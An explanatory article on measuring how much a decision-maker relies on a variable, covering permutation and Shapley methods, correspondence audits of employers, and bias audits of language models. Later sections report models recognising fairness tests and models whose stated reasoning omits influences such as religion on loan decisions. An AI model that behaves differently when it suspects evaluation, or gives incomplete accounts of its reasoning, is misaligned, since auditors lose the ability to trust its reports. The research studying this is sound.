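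r − b = 2β1 [Cov(T, X1) − β2 Cov(X1, X2)]

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If T is the decision, the expression reduces to 2β1² for standardized variables. If T is an outcome unrelated to X1, and X1 is also unrelated to X2, both terms are zero whatever the size of β1.

The result can also be negative. If neat writers did slightly worse at university, with a covariance of −0.2, the formula would give −0.2, and scrambling would make the marks better forecasts. Vebman's loss that weighs decisions by their consequences behaves similarly. For bail decisions, it compares how serious a judge's mistakes are with and without the real values of a variable. The figure is positive if using the variable helps the judge avoid mistakes and negative if it causes them.

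So an importance of zero, measured against the outcome, may mean that the decision-maker ignores the variable or that they use it without benefit. Repeating the calculation with the decision as the target distinguishes the two.

### Used in opposite directions

The judge described earlier relied heavily on the defendant's sex, but its average effect was zero because the judge was harsher on men in violent cases and on women in the rest. Raskutti and colleagues give an extreme example in which the output is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. The two flips together determine the output, even though knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it.

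Imagine a recruiter who hires only women for reception jobs and only men for warehouse jobs. Half the applicants for each job are women, and the two jobs attract equal numbers. The recruiter hires half the women and half the men, so the difference in hiring rates and the correlation between sex and hiring are both zero. But scrambling the applicants' sex changes half of the decisions.

Average effects and correlations both mislead here even though sex and job are independent, so checking that a variable is uncorrelated with the others doesn't prevent the error. Scrambling can also fail if the investigator applies it to a poor surrogate model. A regression that gives sex and job separate weights, with no term for their combination, predicts a 50% chance of hiring for everyone, so scrambling sex doesn't change its predictions. The investigator can detect this mistake from the surrogate's squared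 error, which is 0.25 when a model that allowed for the combination would have none, or from the hiring rates within each job, which are 0% for one sex and 100% for the other.

### Decisive but almost constant

A visa officer refuses every applicant with a criminal record. One applicant in 1,000 has one, and 80% of applicants would otherwise qualify. Replacing each applicant's criminal-record entry with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes the entry for about 0.2% of applicants and the decision for 80% of those, or 0.16% of all applicants. Measured reliance on the criminal record is therefore very low, even though having one leads to refusal regardless of anything else in the application.

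Vebman regards this sensitivity to the caseload as an advantage, since a variable with a large effect on a hypothetical case may have little importance for a typical one. That is right for someone who wants to know how the officer reaches most decisions, but wrong for someone with a criminal record who wants to know why the officer refused them. A measure defined by Raskutti and colleagues suits the person who was refused better. It is the largest difference in output between two cases that differ only in the variable, and for the criminal record it is 1, the highest possible value. Like worst-case scrambling, though, it does not depend on how common each value is.

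Reporting the variable's effect alongside r − b, as in the comparison of judges, reveals the problem. But past decisions may not be enough to estimate that effect. A random sample of 1,000 files has a 37% chance of including no applicant with a criminal record, and it would then contain no evidence of the officer's strictest rule.

### The dispute over crediting unused variables

The measures so far describe a decision-maker over many cases. Shapley values are normally used to explain a single decision, and since about 2019 researchers have disagreed about whether such an explanation should credit a variable the model doesn't use.

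The calculation of Shapley values starts with the average output and reveals the case's variables one at a time. Each step updates the expected output given the variables revealed so far. A variable's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that variable is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output.

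The dispute is about what values to assume for the variables that are still hidden. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known variables' values. The observational (or conditional) version draws them only from cases that match on the known variables.

Take an applicant whose income and savings are both 2, and suppose the bank uses rule B, so the expected score is also 2. If savings come first, they account for all of it and income adds nothing. If income comes first, the interventional version still expects average savings, so income again adds nothing. The observational version now expects savings of 1.8, so it credits income with 1.8 and leaves 0.2 for savings. Averaging the two orders gives income 0.9 and savings 1.1. For all three rules, the credit for income is:

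| Credit for income, out of a score of 2 | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Observational | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Observational credit has the same weakness as the first row of the earlier table. A related population measure, which *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* calls Shapley importance, shows why. With two variables, income's Shapley importance is the average of the variance income explains alone and the rise in loss when the model is refitted without it. This average is 0.595, 0.405 and 0.475 for the three rules, so income gets substantial credit even under rule B.

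Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the observational version rests on a mistake about causation. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the inputs entered into the algorithm. A person's true income and savings may affect each other, but this doesn't matter for explaining the algorithm, because its inputs are the only causes of its output. Changing the income entered on the form doesn't change the savings entry. The hidden inputs should therefore keep their ordinary distribution, as the interventional version assumes.

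In Janzing and colleagues' simplest example, two yes/no variables are always equal and the model outputs the first. The observational version of Shapley values divides the credit equally between them, though the model's formula doesn't include the second. The argument mattered in practice for SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, because its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, had defined the values observationally and used the interventional calculation as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional calculation was the right one, and that attempts to bring it closer to the observational definition would make the explanations worse.

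Chen and colleagues replied in 2020 that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They favoured the interventional version in their loan example and the observational one in their gene example. They also fitted a linear model to health records from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The observational version still gave credit to body mass index, and gave less to the variables the model used.

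Chen and colleagues suggest that the observational version could help to detect bias, since a model may still depend on a sensitive trait through its proxies after the trait is removed. The interventional version would give the removed trait zero credit. But they acknowledge that checking correlations would also find the proxies, and observational credit can't show whether a model uses a trait directly or only something related to it. Their gene example also supports the observational version less than it first appears to. When they fitted a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, the interventional version spread the credit across those genes too.

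The main concern of those who oppose interventional calculations is that they use cases that could not occur, which Borgonovo and colleagues also raised about unrestricted scrambling. In the bank example, income and savings differ by more than 1.34 for fewer than three in 1,000 real applicants, but after scrambling they differ by that much in about a third of cases.

Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland made this argument for risk management. They warned that the interventional version gives implausibly large credit to highly correlated variables, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). For example, suppose a surrogate model gives income a weight of 10 and savings a weight of −9. For the applicant with 2 of each, the interventional credits are 20 for income and −18 for savings, though the score is only 2. The observational credits are a more believable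 2.9 and −0.9.

Whether the weights of 20 and −18 are wrong depends on where they came from. If the bank uses that formula, they are correct, and an applicant who misreported only their income could change the score greatly. If an analyst estimated the weights from past decisions, the data contain very few applicants whose income and savings differ much, so the large opposing weights may be an accident of the sample. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, Hooker and Mentch found that scrambling ranked the variables correctly in a linear model, which matched the true relationship, but overrated the correlated pair in random forests and neural networks. As with scrambling, the objection counts against surrogates and gives no reason to say that rule B uses income.

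Some researchers have looked for a compromise. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed Shapley values that stay close to realistic data. Chen and colleagues classify this method as observational, while Sarpong and Commey describe it as interventional but limited to realistic combinations. *RelShap* (2026) accounts for variables that are calculated from others. In its two-variable example, half of the calculated variable's credit moves to the variable it came from. That may suit someone tracing a prediction back to its original data, but it would again credit an input that the rule might not use.

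In Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, the interventional version measures how the output would change if someone forced a variable to take another value, while the observational version measures how learning the variable's value changes the output that an observer should expect. The first measures reliance and the second predictive importance, so Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to measure reliance. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which version they used, because the two generally differ when variables are correlated.

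Both conditional and interventional measures remain in use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for a conditional measure. Existing software calculated that measure, but without intervals that had established guarantees. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one variant clearest, even though it draws each hidden variable separately and so creates even more impossible cases than the usual interventional version.

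Neither version removes the uncertainty about which model to explain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers correlated variables that contribute equally to generating the data. If the first variable gets more conditional credit in one model, the second gets more in some other equally accurate model.

Even with a known rule, a variable that the rule uses can have an interventional Shapley value of zero, as an unused variable always does. Raskutti and colleagues point out that this can happen if revealing the variable raises the expected output in some orders and lowers it in others. They do not claim that this is common. Scrambling with squared loss avoids the problem when f is known, because squared changes cannot cancel.

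## Measuring reliance by changing one variable at a time

An investigator who can change one variable in a case and resubmit it doesn't need a surrogate model and won't be misled by correlations in past cases. The results still depend on which cases the investigator picks and how consistent the decision-maker is.

### The procedure

The investigator begins with a random sample of the cases the decision-maker ordinarily sees, because reliance is an average over those cases. Real files with one altered entry are better than invented files. The investigator makes two versions of each case that differ only in X and submits them far enough apart that nobody recognizes them as a pair.

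Researchers can also randomize several variables at once. In a factorial vignette study, participants judge short descriptions of people whose characteristics are combined in many different ways. In a conjoint study, participants usually choose between two profiles, each a list of randomly drawn attributes. Since the attributes are independent, the average effect of each is the average decision with it minus the average decision without it. Researchers can therefore estimate the effects of many variables from one set of answers, and can also test whether the effect of one depends on another. But random combinations can be absurd, such as a 22-year-old applicant with 15 years of experience.

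*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a vignette study in which medical staff judged simulated patients with low back pain. Only female staff rated female patients higher than male patients for antidepressants and mental-health referrals, so a study with only male staff would have missed the effect.

Decision-makers also contradict themselves. A loan officer who reads the same file twice may approve it once and refuse it once. If the postal code had changed between the two readings, an investigator could wrongly attribute the different decisions to it. To guard against this, the investigator submits some cases twice without changing anything. The rate at which those decisions differ is the noise floor.

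Suppose an officer approves a certain file 70% of the time with a northern postal code and 50% of the time with a southern one. Two readings of different versions disagree 50% of the time. Two readings of the northern version disagree 42% of the time, and two readings of the southern version 50%, for an average of 46%. The excess is 4 percentage points, or 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 effect. The same holds for any two approval rates p and q:

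[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

So the rate of changed decisions minus the noise floor gives the mean squared effect of X. Multiplying this effect by the chance that scrambling changes X, which is one half when both values are equally common, gives r − b.

The noise floor can be large. Young and Matthews cite a study in which an AI agent making clinical decisions changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs, with rates from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled substances. An audit that reports only how often decisions flip can't separate reliance from this inconsistency.

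### A worked calculation

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

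The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It treated both applicants alike in the other 22,628. The gap in acceptance rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

To calculate the standard error, we score each pair 1 if only the White-named applicant succeeded, −1 if only the Black-named applicant did, and 0 otherwise. The scores have a mean of 0.0212 and a mean square of 1,396/24,024, or 0.0581. Their variance is 0.0581 − 0.0212² = 0.0577, so the standard deviation is 0.240. Dividing by the square root of 24,024 gives a standard error of 0.155 percentage points and a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points. Gao and colleagues published the same interval, although their method allows for several pairs sharing one job advertisement.

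Changing the name changed 5.8% of the decisions. If half of all applicants had Black names, scrambling would switch the group half the time, so it would change 2.9% of decisions, with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. If GPT-3.5's answers were perfectly repeatable, r − b would be 0.029, or about 0.010 if only a tenth of applicants had Black names.

The 2.12-point gap measures who gained overall. It understates how much the model used the names, because the 443 decisions that favoured the Black-named applicant cancel out 443 of those that went the other way.

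### Fictitious applicants and real employers

Researchers ran such experiments on employers long before they ran them on language models. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and planned four pairs of applications for each job. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, drawn from about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. The researchers also randomized the applicant's sex and age, and later club memberships and pronouns, so one experiment measured the effects of many variables. They recorded whether the company tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

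Companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for the other characteristics, Kline and colleagues estimated that a Black name lowered the contact rate by 2.05 percentage points (standard error 0.17). The estimated average effect of a female name was 0.02 points (standard error 0.30).

Race and sex each split the applications in half, so their standard errors differ because of the design. Each job received equal numbers of Black and White names, which cancelled out differences between jobs, but the number of women per job was left to chance. Matching the sexes in the same way might have made the estimate for sex as precise as the one for race. Without matching, that precision would take about three times as many applications.

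The near-zero average for sex hides a great deal of discrimination. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. For race the standard deviation was 1.9 points, around an average that was clearly above zero. Mean squared effects include both the average and the spread:

- **Race:** 0.0205² + 0.0185² = 0.00076
- **Sex:** 0² + 0.0267² = 0.00071

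By this measure, the companies relied on sex almost as much as on race. For both, r − b is at least 0.0004, and it is higher if effects also differ between jobs at the same company.

Random error makes squared estimates too large on average, because positive and negative errors don't cancel out after squaring. Kline and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each company's squared standard error. This serves the same purpose as subtracting a noise floor, which they could not measure directly because sending an employer the same application twice would arouse suspicion.

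These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.029 for GPT-3.5, so they don't show that employers relied on names 70 times less. Gao and colleagues could see how the model responded to both versions of every application. For employers, we know only the average gaps across each company's jobs, and large effects in opposite directions on individual applications can cancel out in those averages. A fair comparison would use average gaps for both, which are similar, at 2.12 and 2.05 points.

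### Admissions readers and a randomized score

Fictitious applications are impractical when a decision takes months and involves essays and references. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) instead randomized one piece of information about real applicants to a selective American university. Admissions readers saw each application beside a computer-generated score from 1 to 10 based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission.

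Deliberately giving some applicants misleading scores would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose one of the models and showed its score to the reader. The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants, and for them chance determined whether the reader saw the higher or the lower score.

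The admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when readers saw the higher score, with a standard error of 0.33, so the result is compatible with no effect. Larger disagreements between the models did not consistently produce larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the readers saw had little effect on their decisions.

That conclusion is a little strong. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an effect at the top of the interval would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

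The experiment also shows how easily predictive importance can be mistaken for reliance. The researchers had trained the models to predict admission, so admission rates would have risen with the displayed score even if every reader had ignored it. Lee and colleagues nevertheless take the steady rise they found as evidence that the scores were "consequential inputs". Only the random choice between scores provides evidence about reliance.

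Even so, the experiment doesn't capture readers' full reliance on the score. When the two models disagreed, their scores differed by about two points on average. Scrambling scores among all applicants would change them by more than three points on average and sometimes give a very weak applicant a 10. Readers may have given the score little weight, or used it but disregarded small differences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these possibilities.

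### Quantitative Input Influence

For software, Datta and colleagues turned random replacement into a general method, which they called Quantitative Input Influence, or QII. The investigator first chooses a quantity of interest, Q, such as the share of women a system approves. The influence of an input is then

Q(real cases) − Q(cases with that input replaced at random).

The choice of Q determines what the investigator learns. If Q is the share of people who keep their original decision, influence equals the share of decisions that scrambling changes. If Q is the difference in approval rates between men and women, influence shows which inputs produce that difference. In a classifier that predicted income from census data, marital status had more influence on the gap between the sexes than sex did, so the classifier was using marital status as a proxy for sex.

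Datta and colleagues tested the method by training classifiers with and without gender as an input. For a logistic regression classifier that predicted income, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 with gender included and 0.215 without it, a change that an auditor looking only at correlations would hardly have noticed. But the measured influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly zero.

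They also planted discrimination of a known size. They assigned people random ZIP codes, then rejected everyone in a protected group who had one of a chosen set of codes. As they increased the share of codes in that set, the measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion. This check is useful for any audit, because a method that can't detect planted bias can't be used to rule out real bias.

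Changing inputs one at a time can miss some kinds of dependence. Suppose a bank approves anyone with either high income or high savings. An applicant who has both will be approved whichever one the investigator changes. Datta and colleagues therefore also defined the influence of a set of inputs, which the investigator measures by replacing all the inputs in the set at once.

### Audits of language models

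The results for GPT-3.5 no longer describe how language models treat job applicants. Gao and colleagues found that every model in their study released since 2024 either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names. Three models show how the size of the gap can differ from how much the model responds to names:

| Model | Gap in favour of White names (percentage points) | Pairs with different decisions | Share of those pairs favouring the Black name |
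|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 5.8% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | 65% |

Llama's decisions changed most often, yet 40% of the changes favoured the White name. Gemma changed the fewest decisions of any model released since 2024, so even newer models with no significant racial gap gave different answers in at least 2.3% of pairs. Some of these changes may be noise, since setting the temperature to zero does not make every model fully repeatable. Others may be responses to particular names rather than to race.

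Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated job applications, credit files and emergency patients from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, and its interval included zero.

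Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Candidates at the top of the list gained an average of 0.11 places because of their position, an effect roughly equal to or larger than any demographic difference they measured.

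In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on 56 written pain cases. They gave each case eight patient identities, covering four races and both sexes, and either stated the identity or signalled it with a name. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms, using the same random seed for both. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this larger study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every difference in pain ratings was statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a 10-point scale.

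The evidence on opioid decisions was weaker. A smaller study in the same paper, of four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Differences between models were also far larger than differences between patients. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings, so a hospital can't assume that an audit of one configuration applies to another.

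These results are evidence against large average biases, but they do not show that reliance on race or sex is zero. Comparing group averages would miss the recruiter who hires only women for reception and only men for the warehouse. To detect that pattern, auditors would need to report how often individual decisions change and subtract the noise floor.

### Names, suspicion and the choice of cases

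Because a name can signal social class as well as race, researchers need further evidence before they attribute the effect of a name to race. Kline and colleagues compared contact rates for different first names within each combination of race and sex. They found no significant differences, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to race and sex. Researchers can't make this check if they use only one name per group. A simple control for language models would be to swap one White name for another. If that changed as many decisions as swapping a White name for a Black one, the changes would not be evidence of reliance on race.

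Stating the patient's or applicant's race avoids the ambiguity of names, but a model might treat an explicit label more cautiously because developers train language models to be careful about protected characteristics. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of signal could even reverse the direction of the apparent bias. Auditors should use signals that appear in the real files, preferably several.

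Decision-makers may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications and never used the same name twice at one company. Language models can receive each request in isolation, but the request itself can reveal that it is a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases.

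The models' ties are not evidence for or against a hidden preference, because otherwise identical applications give a model little reason to rank one above another. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those as fairness tests just as often. When the applications also differed in quality, the models volunteered that they were seeing a fairness test only 2% of the time. When asked a multiple-choice question, they said so 70% of the time, but they also said so 74% of the time for lists with no demographic contrast. Leading questions can therefore greatly exaggerate how often a model recognizes an audit.

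The effect of one variable can depend on the others. In the employer experiment, a female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 points for White applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. Listing an LGBTQ club lowered the rate by 1.6 points for White applicants but had no significant effect for Black applicants. Results from a few cases may not hold for others. This is a concern for audits that use few profiles, such as Vohra and Ravikiran's, which has 12 for each type of decision.

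The same dependence means that both groups must have the same cases. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the racial difference in ratings seemed to shift by 0.32 points against Black applicants. But in that part of the test, the Black and White names were on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the shift fell to 0.01 points.

### Stated reasons compared with measured reliance

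Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can accurately report what they rely on, although asking them would be much easier than changing one variable at a time. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their own responses often have no direct access to the causes. In their view, people judge whether something is a plausible cause and report that judgement as if they had observed it.

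In four experiments, Wilson et al. changed parts of a complex situation, measured how the changes affected participants' responses, and then asked participants what effect each part had had. Participants said that some parts with substantial effects had made no difference, and that others with little or no effect had mattered a great deal. Critics replied that some experiments in this line of research used unsuitable statistical tests, and that the better question is when people can report their reasons accurately.

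Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train them to have particular preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as between two apartments. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, so one might prefer low ceilings and another high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices without revealing the weights.

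They then measured the weights the models used in new choices, as in a conjoint study, and separately asked the models to report them. The reported and measured weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, did little or no better than chance. Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, including for characters whose weights had not appeared in that training.

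A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the measured weights. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves nearly half unexplained. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that the models may have learned facts about their preferences during training, which they could recall without observing how they reach a decision. The main risk for an investigator is that these facts could become outdated, because later training might change how a model chooses without changing how it describes itself.

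Models' written reasoning often omits influences that auditors care about. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They used AI to suggest characteristics that might matter and to write versions of each case with and without them. They looked for characteristics that significantly affected a model's decisions but that the model rarely cited in its reasoning. They found at least one in every model, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every such effect of sex or race favoured women or minority applicants.

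In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. For one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and an acceptable risk in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

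That percentage probably overstates the omission, because Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one response to each version, and some of the changed decisions may have been noise. If so, religion had not affected those decisions, and the model was right not to cite it. Repeating each version several times would show which changes were real. Noise doesn't explain the overall effect of religion, which was far too consistent across 2,500 applications to be chance.

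Mentioning a variable does not prove reliance on it either. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) accounts for both kinds of error by measuring the correlation, across many edits, between whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentioned the edit. If 20 of 100 edits change the decision, and the explanations mention 10 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80, the correlation is 0.375. A model can't score well by mentioning everything, because its explanations would give no information about which edits mattered.

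Asking a model what would have changed its decision is also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models tend to propose changes much larger than necessary. A refused applicant might learn that doubling their income would have secured the loan, when a small increase would have been enough.

Explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who read a model's explanation were better at predicting its answers to altered questions, although the benefit depended on how the questions were altered. An investigator with a limited budget could therefore start by testing the variables that a decision-maker mentions. But sensitive variables need testing whether or not the decision-maker mentions them, since Claude's explanations would rarely have led anyone to test religion.

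## Estimating reliance from recorded decisions

An investigator who has only records of past decisions must scramble X in the inputs to a surrogate model of the decision-maker. The estimate of reliance will be wrong if the surrogate responds to X differently from the decision-maker.

### The procedure

Suppose an investigator has one judge's files from 10,000 bail hearings and wants to know how much the judge relies on the defendant's age. The steps are:

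1. Define the decision and the cases. D could be 1 for detention and 0 for release. The cases should be hearings at which the judge had a choice, so the investigator leaves out defendants whom the law required the judge to detain.
2. List what the judge saw. W should cover as much as possible of what was in front of the judge at the hearing, and nothing that happened later.
3. Fit a surrogate that predicts D from X and W. The target must be the judge's decision. A model fitted to new arrests would describe the defendants instead.
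4. Check the surrogate on hearings held back from the fitting.
5. Scramble age over all pairs of hearings and calculate the scrambled loss, r.
6. Calculate the baseline loss, b, on the same hearings and subtract it.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 on many resampled sets of hearings (a bootstrap) to get a confidence interval.

In step 4, the surrogate should be right on average at each value of X, as well as accurate on the held-back hearings. If the judge detained 50% of defendants under 25 and the surrogate predicts 40%, the estimate of reliance on age will be wrong even if the surrogate predicts most hearings well.

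The investigator should calculate r and b on held-back hearings too, because a flexible model can memorize the hearings it was fitted to. A common method is to divide the hearings into five parts, fit the surrogate on four and measure on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been held back once. Fisher and colleagues show that their estimates of r and b are unbiased for a model chosen in advance. They also prove that the same data can be used for both fitting and measuring if the class of models is simple enough for the sample size.

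The investigator must refit the surrogate on each bootstrap sample, because an interval that treats the surrogate as fixed will usually be too narrow. The estimate of r is approximately normal in large samples, as Vebman notes, but it is centred on the scrambled loss of the fitted surrogate, which may differ from the true r. If several decisions share a lawyer or a hearing, the investigator should resample all the decisions from that lawyer or hearing together, and keep copies of the same case in the same part when splitting the data.

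### Scrambling over all pairs

Breiman's method shuffles a variable once, so the answer depends partly on the luck of the shuffle. The all-pairs estimator removes that luck by giving each case the value of X from every other case in turn. For n cases, where case i has decision dᵢ and values xᵢ and wᵢ,

r = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(dᵢ, f(xⱼ, wᵢ))

Suppose four loan applications have the same income and debts. The officer approved both applications from the north, but approved one from the south and refused the other. As in the earlier example, f is 0.9 for north and 0.3 for south.

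| Application | Decision | Loss with its own code | Losses with the other three codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Approved | 0.01 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 |
| North | Approved | 0.01 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 |
| South | Approved | 0.49 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.49 |
| South | Refused | 0.09 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.09 |

The twelve losses in the last column have an average of r = 0.35, and the four in the column before it have an average of b = 0.15. Reliance is the difference, r − b = 0.20. Fisher and colleagues leave out each case's own value when calculating r because including it would bring r closer to b.

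With 10,000 hearings, the formula needs 99,990,000 predictions. Vebman's shortcut avoids most of them when X has few distinct values. If n_c cases have the value c, then

r = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σ_c (n_c − 1[xᵢ = c]) × L(dᵢ, f(c, wᵢ))

where 1[xᵢ = c] is 1 if case i itself has the value c and 0 otherwise. The surrogate makes one prediction per case for each distinct value, and the formula counts it as often as the value occurs among the other cases. The result is identical, but a yes/no variable needs only 20,000 predictions.

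Fisher and colleagues give two other ways to save computing time. One splits the sample in half and swaps X between the halves. The resulting estimate is also unbiased, but it uses far fewer pairs, so it is noisier. The other applies to linear models with squared loss, for which r depends only on sums that can be computed in a single pass through the data.

### What the estimate assumes

The estimate requires overlap, an adequate surrogate, and no unrecorded variable that both affects the decisions and is related to X.

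An investigator can check overlap by counting how many scrambled cases have no similar real case. If scrambling often assigns an age of 19 to someone with 20 years of convictions, the surrogate is extrapolating to cases unlike any real ones, and its predictions for them are unreliable.

Held-back cases can show that a surrogate is inadequate, but only if the investigator checks the kinds of cases it gets wrong. For example, the regression missed the recruiter's preference for women at reception and men in the warehouse, and checking the averages for men and for women would not have revealed this.

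We can't tell from the records whether an important variable is missing. A missing variable distorts the difference between r and b if it varies with X, as the accent does in the loan officer example. But suppose the judge detains more people on days when the jail has space, and space is unrelated to age. Leaving out space then raises r and b by the same amount, so the difference still measures how much the average decision changes with age.

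Even an unrelated omission can hide reliance. The same recruiter would appear to ignore sex if the records did not include the job.

### Bounds when some decisions are missing

Sometimes the data and assumptions determine only a range for f, a situation statisticians call partial identification. Vebman illustrates this with the admissions officer from earlier, who admits only applicants with race = 0, sex = 1 and a score of at least 6. Researchers don't have the school's records, so they survey the 10,000 applicants, and 8,313 reply. Whether students reply depends partly on how hard they studied, which the researchers can't see, so the researchers can't assume that students who replied had the same chance of admission as similar students who didn't.

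The researchers can still put limits on f by supposing that the officer admitted none of the missing students, or all of them. Vebman multiplies the admission rate among students who replied by the response rate to get the lower limit, then adds the non-response rate to that result to get the upper limit. For students with a given set of characteristics, f is between 0.831 and 1 if everyone who replied got in, and between 0 and 0.169 if no one who replied did.

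To turn these into limits on r, Vebman takes each scrambled case and uses whichever end of the range gives the smaller loss, then whichever gives the larger. With squared loss, a case in which scrambling changes the decision adds between 0.69 and 1, and any other case adds between 0 and 0.028. The shares of changed decisions worked out earlier for the full pool of applicants give these ranges:

| Variable | Decisions changed by scrambling | Lowest r | Highest r |
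|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.0% | 0.124 | 0.203 |
| Race | 12.8% | 0.088 | 0.153 |
| Score | 3.7% | 0.026 | 0.064 |

The ranges for sex and race overlap, but both lie above the range for score. The officer therefore relies more on sex and race than on scores, but the survey can't show whether sex or race matters more. Vebman's own ranges, which describe only the students who replied, lead to the same conclusion.

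This conclusion depends on a high response rate. If fewer than about 79% of students had replied, the ranges for race and score in the table would also overlap.

### The response rate in the bounds

Vebman's limits use the wrong response rate. Let f₁(x) be the admission rate among students with characteristics x who replied, f₀(x) the rate among those who didn't, and p(x) the share of students with those characteristics who replied. Then

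f(x) = f₁(x) × p(x) + f₀(x) × [1 − p(x)]

Since f₀(x) could be anything from 0 to 1, f(x) lies between f₁(x)p(x) and f₁(x)p(x) + 1 − p(x). Vebman uses the overall response rate in place of p(x), which is correct only if students are equally likely to reply whatever their characteristics.

Suppose only 20% of students with some combination of characteristics reply, and none of those who replied were admitted. Vebman's method would put the officer's admission rate for such students at 17% at most, but the true rate could be as high as 80%.

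The problem doesn't show up in the simulation because its officer looks only at race, sex and score, so students who match on all three have the same chance of admission whether or not they reply. The limits would therefore contain the truth at any response rate, but the researchers in the example don't know this. The problem doesn't show up in Vebman's proof that the limits are as narrow as possible either, because the proof's examples work only if replying is unrelated to the characteristic in question.

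Response rates in the example are far from equal. Under the rule printed in the paper, about 8% of applicants with race = 0 and sex = 0 would reply, compared with 98% of those with race = 1 and sex = 1. The overall rate would be about 41%, but Vebman reports 83%, so the simulation can't have used the printed rule.

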